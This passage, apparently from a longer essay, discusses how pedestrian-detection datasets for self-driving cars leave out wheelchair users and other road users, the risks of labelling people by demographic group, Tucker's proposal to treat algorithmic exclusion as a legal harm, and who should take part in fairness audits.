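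*WheelPose* also omits wheelchair users with amputations, because all its figures have four limbs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and interviewed two people with limb loss about future versions. They also had people rate how realistic the movements looked. Removing the lowest-rated tenth improved detection slightly more than removing a random tenth, but the difference in scores (69.4 against 69.0) is too small to prove much.

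After any repair, the team should repeat the tests with people who played no part in it. It should also check that the detector hasn't become worse for everyone else or started making the vehicle brake for shadows.

### The case against naming groups

Each of these steps involves sorting people, which can harm them too. A longer list of categories for people would have made ImageNet, the photo collection behind much of modern image recognition, worse. It once had 2,832 such categories. In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2020), Yang, Qinami and colleagues judged 1,593 of them offensive or sensitive. They found that people could reliably recognise only 158 of the rest from a picture. A photograph can't show that someone is a philanthropist, for example.

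Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the dangers of collecting demographic data to make systems fairer. The most immediate is misclassification. Asking people directly is usually the most accurate method, but many won't answer. Annotators and software can label everyone, but their labels are guesses, and some characteristics aren't visible. People placed in the wrong group may lose a service or feel that the system denies who they are.

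Surveillance is another danger, because a detector that recognises wheelchairs can also pick disabled people out of stored street recordings. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that disadvantaged communities often become the most closely watched, often with the stated aim of serving them better. Users of the dating app Grindr became much less willing to share their HIV status once they learned the company had passed it to analytics firms.

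Categories can also make identities look more fixed than they are. A person may use a wheelchair on some days and walk on others. Race and gender can depend on who is looking and when, and a dataset that records them once treats them as permanent. Finally, the organisation that holds the data gets to define fairness. It can adjust its system to score well on its chosen measure without helping the people concerned very much, or use the measurement to avoid asking whether it should run the system at all.

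But a team that collects no demographic data can't find out whom its system fails. Researchers had to add age labels before they could see that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. Simson and colleagues found information on disability in 3 of 36 datasets used for fairness research, and none of the experiments they surveyed used it. They attribute some of this neglect to the same concerns about privacy and oversimplification, but disabled people have gained little from it.

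A team can avoid much of the conflict by using finer labels only for testing, not for training. A car can learn the broad class "person", while the finer labels stay in a small test set made with volunteers who know its purpose. These labels can describe what is visible, such as "using a wheelchair", without claiming that someone is disabled. This separation doesn't work when the car needs the finer category while driving, for example to slow down near children. In that case, the team can have the car use the category only when needed, without storing it.

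### Should the law treat exclusion as a harm in its own right?

Most proposals for fair AI deal with systems that make worse or biased decisions about some groups. Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, argues that a system can also harm people by producing no result for them. For instance, a lender's software may need five years of formal income records and so fail to evaluate someone who has done informal work. A bias audit that compares approvals and refusals would miss that person, who received neither.

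Tucker, an economist at MIT, wants lawmakers to take this "algorithmic exclusion" as seriously as bias and discrimination. She would add it to American bills on algorithmic bias and to the risk assessments in the EU's AI Act, and have auditors identify people who lack the data a system needs. In the proposal, she doesn't specify what should happen after auditors identify these people.

Her definition covers missing data about an individual at the moment of prediction. The case of a wheelchair user in front of a car differs because the cameras have recorded the person and only the class is missing, but the argument still applies well. The nuScenes benchmark could pass any test for bias between its classes, because none of them includes wheelchair users. A law that named exclusion as a harm would give a regulator grounds to ask about these users.

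A missing class leaves no empty field, so a program can't detect it in the way that Tucker expects will make exclusion easy to monitor. A rule about class lists would therefore have to require companies to compare their lists with lists from elsewhere, as in the first step of the audit.

She also makes two exceptions: people who have chosen to leave no data, and systems whose predictions would hurt the people concerned, such as those that look for undocumented immigrants. Both exceptions fit the worry about surveillance. A pedestrian detector is an easier case than most, because nearly everyone benefits when a car detects them, and someone crossing a road can't opt out of encountering cars.

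### Who should decide, and what no audit can find

What the code does to each category is a question of fact that engineers can answer. The people who bear the risk should also help decide whether a group gets its own class and how high a miss rate is acceptable. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend that people pool their data and control it jointly, through a cooperative or an independent trustee. Members would help choose the categories and decide what counts as fair. For example, when Indigenous tribes in the United States have run their own data collection, they have rejected outside definitions of membership based on "blood quantum".

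Such groups need some technical expertise, and Andrus and Villeneuve doubt that companies will work with them without legal or public pressure. Babies and animals can't take part, so parents, vets and animal welfare groups would have to speak for them. A company still needs one named person who can delay a release over the findings. Regulators should set minimum standards for vehicles on public roads, because the people and animals who encounter a robotaxi never agreed to its terms.

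Even a careful audit can't find a road user who is on no outside list and whom nobody in the discussions mentions. It also can't recover people whom collectors removed before annotation, or animals too small or well hidden for the sensors to record. New kinds of road user will appear after the audit ends, as e-scooters did.

Once the system is in use, the team can keep looking for omissions by giving the public an easy way to report near misses and by regularly reviewing cases in which a car braked for something it couldn't identify. A class for any obstacle also helps, because people can go through its detections, work out what the objects were and add new labels to the list.
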